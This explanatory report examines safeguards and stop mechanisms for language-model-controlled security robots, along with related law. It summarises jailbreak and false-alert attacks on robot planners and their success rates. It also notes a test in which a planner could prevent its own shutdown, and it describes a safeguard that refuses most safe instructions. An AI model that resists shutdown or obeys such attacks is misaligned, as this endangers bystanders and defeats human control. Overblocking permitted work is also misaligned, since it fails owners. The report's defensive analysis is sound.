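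With the best constitution, a model's judgments agreed with people's 84.3% of the time. Automatic rewriting raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Sermanet and colleagues found that a long, detailed constitution held up better when the underlying model was compromised, while a short one relied more on the model being well-intended.

A constitution lacks part of what made governors attractive, because nobody can use model checking to verify the large model that applies its rules. An owner can still read and change the rules.

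Models also have trouble with the limits of a particular robot's body. *ARC* (2026), a paper on certifying robots, reports that every major model tested on the benchmark's second version, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated at least 30% of constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones do better on Google's tests. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. The model stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume only when the area was clear. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026, which tests how a model that directs a robot handles safety and uncertainty. *ARC* objects that a good score on such a test does not determine what a particular robot is allowed to do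 at a particular site. A model could pass every test and still lack a customer's rule that its robot must stay out of the server room.

A planner's own refusals are no substitute for a governor. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. Only four of them, GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, and even those four complied in some. *SayDo* (2026) cites evidence that software agents, like some models in the BadRobot experiments, refuse harmful requests in text but still carry them out.

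### RoboGuard

RoboGuard combines a language model with the older kind of logical check. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.

In the first stage, a language model separate from the planner applies these rules to the robot's current map of places, objects and people. If the map shows a person in a corridor, the model might write a rule against driving into that part of the corridor. It writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. This model never receives the user's instructions, so instructions that deceive the planner do not reach it directly.

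The second stage translates the planner's proposal into the same notation and checks it one step at a time, without using a language model. If the plan satisfies the rules, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a safe one. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the rules from the first stage, whatever the planner proposed, but their proof does not cover whether those rules are the right ones.

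Tests of RoboGuard covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. Each type of attack was tried 210 times, using ten wordings of each behaviour in three simulated settings. The strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard made the unguarded planner comply 92.3% of the time, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. When an attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. RoboGuard did not interfere with any of the safe tasks.

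On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. That test used only 35 harmful prompts, so the attack's true success rate with RoboGuard could plausibly be as high as about 8%. Ravichandran and colleagues think the physical result was better because they could create harder scenes in simulation.

The language model needs to reason in writing before it produces a rule. In a set of office scenes, skipping this step raised the attack success rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

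### Six safeguards under the same attacks

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared RoboGuard with five other safeguards on a simulated household robot, using five types of attack, 300 unsafe instructions and 300 safe tasks. Without a safeguard, the attacks led to the harmful outcome 47.7% of the time. The robot completed only 64.8% of the safe tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it was clumsy, and a more capable planner might do more harm.

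RoboGuard reduced harmful outcomes to 23.9%, a much weaker result than in its original study. This is probably because the household hazards, such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, were more varied than the seven behaviours in that study.

Of the other safeguards, AgentSpec compares each action with fixed rules, and Llama Guard is a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. EMBGuard (2026) is a model that examines a proposed action together with the camera image and names the hazard. RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about every small movement before the robot makes it. The table gives results for these four, with Llama Guard and EMBGuard checking the robot's plans.

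| Safeguard | Harmful outcomes under attack | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 34.1% | 11.7% | 57.9% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 31.2% | 19.4% | 50.5% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

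RoboSafe prevents the most harm, but mainly because it blocks almost every instruction. If one instruction in 1,000 were an attack of this kind (an invented rate), RoboSafe would reduce the expected number of harmful outcomes per 1,000 instructions from about 0.48 to 0.06, but it would also block about 909 harmless instructions. AgentSpec would reduce harmful outcomes only to 0.36 but would block just 34 harmless instructions. Few owners would keep a guard robot that refused nine out of ten orders, and staff would soon look for a way to switch the safeguard off.

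Adding the camera image made both Llama Guard and EMBGuard worse at stopping attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmless household objects in most of the image bias the model towards judging the action safe.

Some of the safeguards are also slow. AgentSpec's rules took almost no time, and Llama Guard and EMBGuard took less than a second per task. RoboGuard took an average of 7.6 seconds per task to adapt its rules to the scene, and RoboSafe took 22.8. The woman in the earlier example would reach the cable before RoboGuard finished, unless it had already written its rules.

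### Wrong perception and indirect harm

A governor cannot protect a person whom the robot has not detected. If the evidence module misses the woman near the cable, she can be electrocuted even if every later step is correct. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In their physical test of the collision order, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. RoboGuard wrote a rule against driving into a person only after the robot's sensors detected someone.

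*HomeGuard* (2026) argues that rule-based safeguards struggle in cluttered places because descriptions of the scene are unreliable and objects can interact in too many ways to list. A room with 50 objects has 1,225 pairs, any of which might be dangerous together. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) cites an estimate that adapting a rule-based governor for a driverless car to one region takes nearly 200 rules. The paper's own governor, tested on a simulated care robot, can bend a rule if expert judgments of similar cases support doing so. This would help a guard robot that came across a live cable its orders did not cover, but it also makes the governor's behaviour harder to verify.

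A governor can miss indirect harm even when the robot perceives everything correctly. Some of RoboGuard's failures occurred because it did not recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Fetching a hammer is harmless, but somebody else may then use it to injure someone. Slocombe and Dennis find the same gap in the Murderbot story, where the ComfortUnit cannot kill its owner but can ask Murderbot for help. Simulation can catch some indirect harm, as it does with the cable, but Dennis and Fisher doubt that it can predict risks to privacy or free will.

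A veto is also too limited for some situations. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether a model can choose among several responses, including refusing, adding a safety condition, asking a question, recovering from a failure and calling a human. A guard robot that cannot tell whether the cable is live could warn the woman and call an electrician, but a yes-or-no check would not produce either response.

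Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. If three safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one in 1,000. But if they all depend on the same camera and it fails to show a person, they all miss that person. An owner gains more from a safeguard with its own sensor, such as a bumper switch, than from another model that uses the same camera.

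Many designers put one safeguard directly before the motors. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a check there can still stop an unsafe action after every earlier defence has failed, but it also causes delays and false stops. Wang and colleagues found that such late checks often intervene when the robot has already carried out part of its plan. The robot may be moving by then, and vetoing its next command does not stop it.

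## Stopping a robot that is already moving

To stop a moving robot, somebody has to notice the problem, have the authority to intervene, and reach a control in time. The control also has to work without relying on the robot's planning software. If each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently, the stop succeeds about 66% of the time.

The staff who wrestled with the dancing robot in Cupertino saw the problem at once but may never have found the control to stop it. In Palisade Research's robot-dog test, a person pressed the shutdown button, but the planner could still prevent the shutdown.

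The robot also has to stay stopped. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its path, and the robot struck the worker. A patrol robot that has paused because of a blocked sensor could also restart suddenly. After an emergency stop, the robot should therefore stay still until a person deliberately resets it. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a mobile robot whose button stays down until someone twists it.

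### Six ways to stop a robot

| Control | What it depends on | Weakness on a guard robot |
|---|---|---|
| Physical button | A person within arm's reach | An intruder can press it too |
| Remote stop | A transmitter and a working radio link | Range, interference and jamming |
| App | A phone, a login, a network and often a server | Slow, and open to stolen credentials |
| Spoken command | A microphone and speech recognition | Noise, impostors and a planner that may not comply |
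| Geographic limit | An accurate map and position | No protection inside the boundary |
| Loss-of-contact timer | A short time limit | No effect while the link is working |

A physical button is the stop control that software is least able to override, because it can cut power to the motors directly. But someone has to get close enough to press it, while the robot may be hitting things. The RBQ, a four-legged robot from Rainbow Robotics, has its button on the rear. The company's *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises users to allow for a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes, so the robot may still hit someone in front of it.

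Some humanoid robots have lacked even a stop button. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, quoted as chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the industry did not have "that easy big red button".

A remote stop lets someone halt the robot without approaching it. In a good design, a handheld transmitter signals a receiver that stops the motors without going through the main computer. OSHA lists radio interference among the causes of control errors, although safety functions have to meet stricter design and testing requirements than a robot's other controls. A command from an app usually takes a longer route, often through the manufacturer's server, and ends at the main computer, the part an intruder is most likely to control.

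A bystander who has no app and cannot see a stop button will shout. If the robot turns speech into text and passes it to a language-model planner, whether it stops depends on the planner. A separate program that detected only a stop word and stopped the motors directly would bypass the planner, but a burglar could also use it to stop the robot.

A geographic limit works even if nobody is watching the robot, but a robot that misjudges its position may cross the real boundary while its map still shows it inside.

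A robot needs more than one of these controls because they fail in different ways. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a company safety rule, requires every robot system to have both a protective stop, which sensors normally trigger, and an independent emergency stop.

### When the robot loses contact

A loss-of-contact timer halts a robot that stops receiving messages from its controller. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes one for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. A remote device has to check in with the robot at set intervals. If a check-in does not arrive in time, Spot turns off its motors, according to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*. For each check-in, the robot sends the device a number, and the device returns it with every binary digit flipped. A crashed program that keeps repeating an old message therefore cannot keep the motors on. A correct reply shows that the link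 is working, but it does not by itself identify the sender, because anyone can flip the digits.

Owners can also set a robot to respond to lost contact in stages. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, Spot records the loss after 10 seconds, starts returning along its route after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and switches itself off after 60. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a robot would cover 21 metres before it turned back.

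Customers can choose much weaker settings. Since software version 3.3, Spot can operate without the emergency-stop service, and it does not need a Keepalive policy either. Even the check-in that Spot's firmware verifies can have a time limit of up to 65,530 seconds, more than 18 hours. An owner therefore needs to ask whether the robot has a timer and how long it is.

It is hard to say what a guard robot should do when it loses contact. If it halts, a burglar with a radio jammer can halt every robot on the site. If it carries on, nobody can stop it remotely. If it returns to base, it moves through the site while nobody can see through its cameras. Halting after a few seconds is probably best on a site that a guard can reach quickly, because the monitoring centre can treat the loss of contact as an alarm and send a guard.

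### Stop categories

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the motors' power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the three categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

- **Category 0** cuts power at once. Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
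- **Category 2** brings the machine to a stop and leaves the power on.

A wheeled robot on level ground can usually make a category 0 stop safely. On a slope it may roll unless it has brakes that engage without power. The ROBOTIS button halts the drive motors but maintains torque to prevent sliding, which is closer to category 2. But a robot with powered motors can move again as soon as its software sends a command, so category 2 gives less protection against an intruder or a faulty planner.

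Spot's emergency-stop service can cut power immediately, which makes the robot drop, or first let it try to stop and sit down.

### Why a humanoid falls

A two-legged robot needs power to hold its knees and hips in place and to make the constant corrections that keep it upright. The humanoid at Shenzhen's Bantian police station is 1.38 metres tall and weighs about 40 kg. If its power were cut when it was one degree off vertical and its body stayed stiff, it would lean by about 25 degrees after 1.2 seconds. With slack joints, it would probably collapse sooner.

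The humanoid would release roughly 250 joules of energy in a fall from standing, compared with about 180 joules of kinetic energy for a 190 kg K5 at top speed. It could therefore seriously hurt someone beside it even if it was standing still before it fell. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

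A controlled stop keeps the motors powered until the robot is stable, which lets it kneel or sit before the power goes off. To do this, the robot needs working balance software, accurate data from its joints and feet, enough charge, and room for another step or two. The stop can be independent of the planner but not of the balance software.

A separate safety controller can limit how much a controlled stop depends on the main computer. It orders the stop and cuts the power if the robot has not settled within a few seconds. An intruder on the main computer could delay the stop by only those few seconds, although the robot might fall when the power is cut.

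Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company added an external safety controller to Digit, its industrial humanoid, which had previously relied on a remote emergency stop. When communication with the controller failed, Digit fell. Agility then installed an onboard safety controller that can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, a controlled stop that takes effect if Digit loses contact. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the emergency stop switch uses the same controlled stop.

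The Robot Report adds that the onboard controller's safety functions meet Performance Level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades for safety controls. Agility still keeps every Digit in the field behind physical barriers because it does not consider these measures enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby. It hopes the next version will work near people without barriers. Agility acknowledges this limit even though it has robots to sell, and the limit matters for security work because a humanoid patrolling a street has no barriers around it.

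### Standards for robots that have to balance

IEEE (2025), an engineers' association, pointed out in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume a machine is fixed in place or stays upright without active control. ISO 25785-1, a planned safety standard, is the main attempt to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance, including two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots.

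ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) project to write a safety standard for humanoid robots won formal approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Carole Franklin of A3, a US automation trade association, expects the standard to be published around May 2028. According to ISO, it was a committee draft by mid-2026, so its requirements could still change.

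The finished standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover a humanoid guarding a shopping centre. It will also leave out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely.

For robots used elsewhere, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 on service robots. The draft of that standard's new edition (ISO, 2024) has sections on instability during travel, autonomous decisions and protection against unauthorised use, but it excludes "military or public force application robots". If the final version keeps that exclusion, the standard could cover a shopping centre's guard robot but not an identical one owned by the police. The new edition was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026.

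In July, ISO (2026) published ISO 18646-5, a set of tests for how well legged robots walk. The tests are not intended to verify safety, so a robot could do well on them without anyone having checked how it stops.

China is planning a much broader set of standards. Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) reports that, under draft guidelines published in August, China aims to have a coordinated system by 2028, including test methods, safety governance and unique identifiers for robots. In December, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard with a one-touch control. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the control would turn off a robot's emotional mode, but it would not stop the robot from moving.

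### A guard that anyone can stop

In a factory, anyone who sees danger should be able to press the stop button, and few people have a reason to misuse it. A guard robot has to work around intruders, who do have a reason. If any bystander can stop the robot, a burglar can too, but if only the owner's staff can stop it, a parent whose child is under its wheels has to wait for them.

Much of this conflict disappears if the public button stops only the robot's movement. An unarmed patrol robot is useful mainly because it watches, records and calls for help, and it can do all three while stationary. The button could stop the motors, send an alert and leave the cameras running until a guard came to reset the robot. Spot already has separate settings for cutting motor power and switching off its computers.

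A burglar would have to come close to the cameras to press such a button. Stopping the robot would still help him, because it could no longer follow him or look round the next corner, and that may be enough on a site with only one robot. The owner also has to keep the stop function off open networks. Otherwise an intruder could trigger it without coming near the robot, as the flaw in the Vision 60's control app allowed.

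### Robots halted by false alerts

Robots that listen for spoken warnings are easier to stop from a distance. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Jonathan Steinberg and Oren Gal, University of Haifa, 2026) tested whether short false safety alerts would halt a simulated household robot.

At each decision, a language model received an image of a room, a task such as fetching a bottle, and a transcript of nearby speech. The researchers inserted an alert of a few ordinary words into the transcript and recorded the model's next action. They tested four models with 15 phrases and seven sets of instructions. One set told the model to trust what it heard, and the other six were different attempts to prevent false stops.

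With the trusting instructions, the models halted in response to 9.6% to 40.4% of the alerts, depending on the model. Without an alert, they halted less than 0.5% of the time. They halted 67.6% of the time on average in response to the five most effective phrases.

Combining different alerts worked better than repeating one, and one model halted in 98.3% of the trials that combined them. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated the alerts as independent evidence of an emergency, although they all came from the same attacker. Giving more weight to several independent warnings is sensible safety engineering, but a transcript does not show whether the warnings are independent.

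Even when told to obey only registered voices, the models still halted for the strongest phrases 57.8% of the time on average, because a model cannot verify a voice from text. Telling them to treat all audio as unreliable cut the rate to 11.7%, but every model then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards.

Even when a robot halted less often, it sometimes failed to keep working. Under the same sceptical instructions, the model Qwen3-VL acknowledged the alert instead of continuing its task in 88% of the attacked trials. Other models sometimes called a human for no reason. Steinberg and Gal warn that people who receive many false calls learn to ignore them.

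The study tested four small or mid-sized models in simulated homes, so the rates may not apply to a patrol robot with a stronger planner. The underlying problem is likely to remain, because a real warning and a false one can contain exactly the same words. A better model could check some claims against its camera, but not others, such as a warning that a part inside the robot is overheating.

Changes outside the model look more promising. When the operator's orders arrived through a separate text channel, false alerts in the audio halted the models in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials, compared with 4.9% to 14% when the orders were also audio. Steinberg and Gal also recommend, but did not test, checking who is speaking before the words reach the model and using hardware or a separate safety program for critical stops.

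### How likely must an alert be?

A robot that cannot tell whether an alert is real has to weigh two possible mistakes. If *p* is the chance that the alert is real, it should halt when

*p* × (cost of ignoring a real alert) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false halt)

Suppose that ignoring a real alert does 1,000 units of harm because the robot injures someone, while a false halt does 10 because a patrol finishes late. The robot should then halt whenever the probability that an alert is real exceeds 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%, so it should halt even if 98 out of 100 alerts are false.

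The table shows how the threshold changes with the situation. All the costs are invented.

| Situation | Cost of ignoring a real alert | Cost of a false halt | Halt if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed robot on a quiet patrol | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Unarmed robot following an intruder | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| Armed robot with nobody to protect | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Armed robot protecting people under attack | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

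An unarmed robot on patrol should stop for almost any warning. During a break-in, stopping for a false warning does more harm, and a warning is also more likely to be false because the intruder has a reason to raise one. Both are reasons for the robot to keep going. But it may have mistaken an employee for an intruder, in which case her shouts to stop would be genuine. An owner could reasonably keep the 1% rule even during a pursuit and accept that some burglars will get away.

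False alerts can also lead a robot to ignore real ones. If a site has one real alert a month and 50 false ones, and the robot cannot tell them apart, *p* is about 2% and the robot should still halt. With 200 false alerts, *p* falls to 0.5%, and under the formula the robot should ignore them all, including the real one. Reducing the harm done by false halts is a better remedy than making the robot less ready to act on alerts. If a halt lasted only a few seconds and the cameras kept running, its harm might fall from 10 to 1, and the threshold for halting would drop to 0.1%.

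Deciding when to halt is much harder if the robot is armed. When nobody needs protection, it should halt if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a warning is real. But when it is protecting people under attack, halting for a false warning could kill as many people as ignoring a real one. If it then halted only when a warning was at least 50% likely to be real, it would keep firing despite a 40% chance that it had the wrong target, but a lower threshold would let attackers stop it by shouting false warnings.

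No threshold solves both problems, and a stop command cannot undo a shot already fired. An owner who arms a robot should therefore keep the weapon locked by default and require a person's approval before each shot. A stop order, genuine or false, would then leave the weapon locked. Requiring approval makes the robot less useful in a sudden attack, which is a strong reason to leave armed defence to people.

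### Supervision from a distance

A human supervisor can judge many alerts better than a planner can. The European Union's new machinery law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the current directive in early 2027. HMS Networks, which sells industrial communications equipment, highlights the law's requirement that autonomous mobile machines have a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information from them and stop them safely from a distance.

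The supervisor may still be too late. Suppose it takes two seconds for the video to arrive, the supervisor to react and the stop signal to reach the robot. A K5 at its top speed travels about 2.8 metres in that time, and braking as hard as in the earlier example adds 0.3 metres. Knightscope's planned K7, at 16 km/h, would travel about 12 metres before stopping. If a child steps out three metres ahead of either robot, only its onboard sensors can prevent a collision. Remote supervision is better suited to slower problems, such as a robot that keeps following the wrong person.

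The robot's communication link can also fail. A link that works 99% of the time is down for about seven minutes in a twelve-hour night. A jammer or a power cut may also disable it just when the robot needs supervision.

The delay grows faster than the number of robots. Suppose each robot needs its supervisor once an hour, at random, for two minutes on average. Fifteen robots would keep one supervisor busy half the time, so half of all urgent calls would arrive while the supervisor was busy with another call. The average wait would be two minutes, according to a standard queueing formula that assumes some calls take much longer than others. With 25 robots it would be ten minutes, and with 30 or more the queue would keep growing.

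Software can shorten the queue of alerts by closing routine ones, as Knightscope's does, but it may close an important one by mistake. It can also move urgent calls to the front if it recognises them. A single control that stops every robot would avoid the queue, but it would leave the whole site without patrols, and any humanoid robots without a controlled stop would fall.

An owner can measure the real delay by staging an incident without warning the supervisor and timing how long the robot takes to stop. OSHA recommends checking robots' stopping performance and safety settings after installation. It also suggests monitoring the settings' checksums, which are short codes calculated from the settings, to detect changes quickly.

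## Law and responsibility for an uncontrolled robot

Most of the rules that apply to security robots were written for other things, such as radio equipment, factory machines, weapons and defective goods. Some are meant to prevent takeovers, unsafe designs or the use of force, while others determine who pays after an injury. Several of the most important rules have just taken effect or will soon.

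| Law or bill | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US bar on new foreign-made mobile robots | In force since 28 July 2026 |
| US bill against adversaries' humanoids in the armed forces (GUARD Act) | The House has passed it; not law |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; design duties from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
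| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Bans on certain uses since February 2025; the EU has moved to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### The American bar on foreign robots

The United States tries to prevent takeovers mainly through its rules on radio equipment. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them there. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that it is barred from authorising, and on 28 July 2026 it added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list.

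The FCC (2026) explains in its public notice that a 2019 law obliges it to list equipment once national security agencies find that it poses an unacceptable risk. A group of agencies convened by the White House had sent such a finding the day before. The agencies said that dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security, and that robots' network connections give attackers a way in. An FCC fact sheet (2026) quotes their warning that hostile actors could spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots".

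The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) breaks the definition into four tests. The device must move over the ground, be able to operate at a distance from a person, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any dock. It must also contain a sensor, a network connection and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote command. Morrison Foerster lists autonomous security platforms as meeting these tests. Drones, connected vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots fall outside the definition.

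A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker builds it in the United States and more than 65% of the cost of its components is domestic, a share that rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries do not count as domestic, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Morrison Foerster says the component test does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products. If that is right, a company could assemble an ordinary patrol robot in the United States from mostly foreign parts and still sell it. Sidley does not mention this waiver and expects that manufacturers will have to calculate component costs.

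The listing has wide exemptions. Shops can still sell models the FCC had already authorised, owners can keep the robots they have, and the listing does not affect purchases or use by the federal government. An immigration agency could therefore buy a new foreign robot that a shopping centre could not. A bill called the American Security Robotics Act would close part of this gap by banning federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by "foreign entities of concern", according to Senator Tom Cotton's office.

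The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, can also exempt a robot or a whole class of robots. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the first two exemptions, in September, went to a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers and an Indian maker of warehouse robots. By late October five more companies had exemptions, including a South Korean maker of guided vehicles, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Applicants have to disclose their owners and suppliers and commit to moving production to the United States. They must also quantify the hiring, investment and square feet of factory space they plan, according to Sidley, though these figures don't affect whether a stranger can log in to the robot.

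The listing could keep a known flaw on the market. The FCC's rules would have stopped manufacturers from changing robots it had already authorised, so on the day of the listing the FCC waived the rules for software updates that protect consumers, until at least 1 January 2029. The waiver does not cover hardware changes, which Unitree says it needs to secure the radio link of the G1's controller. If the FCC authorised the current G1 before July, shops could keep selling the insecure version while a corrected one stayed off the market. Unitree could apply for an exemption, but Morrison Foerster thinks an application is highly unlikely to succeed if the supply chain relies significantly on China. However, Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that in early November the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time.

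### Two bills called the GUARD Act

The Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment (GUARD) Act (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026) is much narrower. It is section 163 of the annual defence authorisation bill, which the House passed on 22 July. The text published by Bill Sponsor would stop the Pentagon from buying or leasing a humanoid robot if a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, made it, supplied its software or could access it remotely. The Pentagon could still obtain one for security testing in isolation from its networks.

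The bill's definition of a humanoid requires arms capable of dexterous manipulation but does not mention legs. It therefore excludes robot dogs and wheeled patrol robots without arms.

A second bill is also called the GUARD Act. The House Select Committee on China's *Endorsements for the GUARD Act* describes this proposal by the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, which would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary countries. Any model they had not reviewed within a year would go on the Covered List automatically. Chen reports that section 163 adopts key elements of this proposal, but the section does not include the review.

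Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to take up the Senate's own defence bill failed on 14 July. Leaders of both chambers negotiated a joint text anyway, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that they expected to release it within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so section 163 has a good chance of becoming law if the negotiators kept it in, which will be unclear until they release the text.

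### Is country of origin a good measure of security?

Where a robot is made is a poor guide to how well it resists intruders. The Vision 60, whose control app let intruders in without a login, comes from an American company. The FCC's definition also doesn't depend on where the software was written. A robot built in an American factory could run Chinese software and pass, while a carefully secured German robot would fail. On this view, a better test would look for weaknesses that make takeovers possible, such as shared keys, unsigned updates and hidden remote access, whoever built the robot.

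Those who consider origin relevant reply that testing the current software gives little evidence of what an update will do, and that the country of origin indicates who can force a manufacturer to misuse its access. Robbins (2026), who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, told a House committee that Chinese companies must by law cooperate with state intelligence. China's 2017 intelligence law does impose this duty. China's 2021 rules on software flaws also require manufacturers to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days, which may be long before owners have a fix.

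Robbins also warns against delay. By the time the United States restricted foreign drones, one Chinese manufacturer accounted for 96% of those detected in American airspace. Less Chinese competition would benefit his members and Agility Robotics, whose chief executive has endorsed Moolenaar's bill as a "market signal". Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but the legal duties they cite are real.

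The reply is a good defence of rules aimed at companies that a hostile government can command. It supports the FCC's listing much less, because the listing treats Sweden and China alike and leaves older Chinese models on sale. Section 163 fits the argument better because it covers software and remote access as well as manufacture. The listing makes more sense as protection against dependence on foreign factories, which was the agencies' other reason for it, and owners worried about takeovers still have to find out who can log in to their robots.

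### European rules on unsafe design

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will also require control systems to withstand malicious interference that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour will have to stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. A robot that went rogue on its own would breach both of these requirements.

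Manufacturers may dispute what "self-evolving" covers. A language-model planner that keeps learning on patrol clearly fits the term. A planner trained only before sale may behave just as unexpectedly, but its maker could argue that it no longer evolves. The argument matters because an outside body must assess machines that rely on self-evolving software for a safety function, while makers can assess most other machines themselves.

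The regulation does not apply to machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. It covers a shopping centre's patrol robot, and most likely also covers the same commercial model when a police force buys it, since that model was not specially designed for police use.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with takeovers more directly. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not put connected products with known exploitable flaws on the EU market. They must also protect their products against unauthorised access and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A robot with the same fixed encryption keys as every other unit would be hard to justify under these rules. But the design duties don't apply to a robot put on the market before that date unless someone later modifies it substantially.

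The Act's reporting duty already applies to robots in use. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a flaw has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. It would not have forced Unitree to report the Bluetooth flaw UniPwn, because the published evidence was a researchers' demonstration and not an attack.

The AI Act mainly affects how a robot uses its cameras. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for narrow purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and then only with authorisation. A police robot that scanned every face in a square to find minor offenders would break this rule even if it was following orders.

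The Act's duties go further for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes remote face recognition and some AI safety components in machines. A patrol robot that only films, talks and follows a route may never count as high-risk. A person must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. These duties were due in stages from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them, so a robot on sale this winter may not have been through the Act's checks.

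### China relies mostly on standards

China has far more police robots on the street than Europe but fewer binding rules specific to them. In July 2024, industry bodies in Shanghai published voluntary guidelines urging makers of humanoid robots to protect human safety and dignity and to set up risk warnings and emergency procedures. National standards for humanoids are still in preparation, including a mandatory ethics standard that the industry ministry proposed this month.

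Existing law still applies. Under China's Civil Code, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from either the manufacturer or the seller. But China does not yet have a binding rule specific to humanoid robots requiring an independent way to stop one in a crowd.

### Rules on armed robots

On 29 November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let the police use robots to kill as a last resort when lives were at risk. The police said they did not plan to fit robots with guns, but wanted to be able to send one in with an explosive charge, as the Dallas police had done in 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. A week later, after protests, the board banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

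The San Francisco robots were remotely controlled, and a senior officer would have had to approve any killing. The dispute was therefore about what owners may do with a robot under their control. A ban on lethal use also limits the harm an intruder could do by taking over a robot, because the police would not have attached an explosive charge to it.

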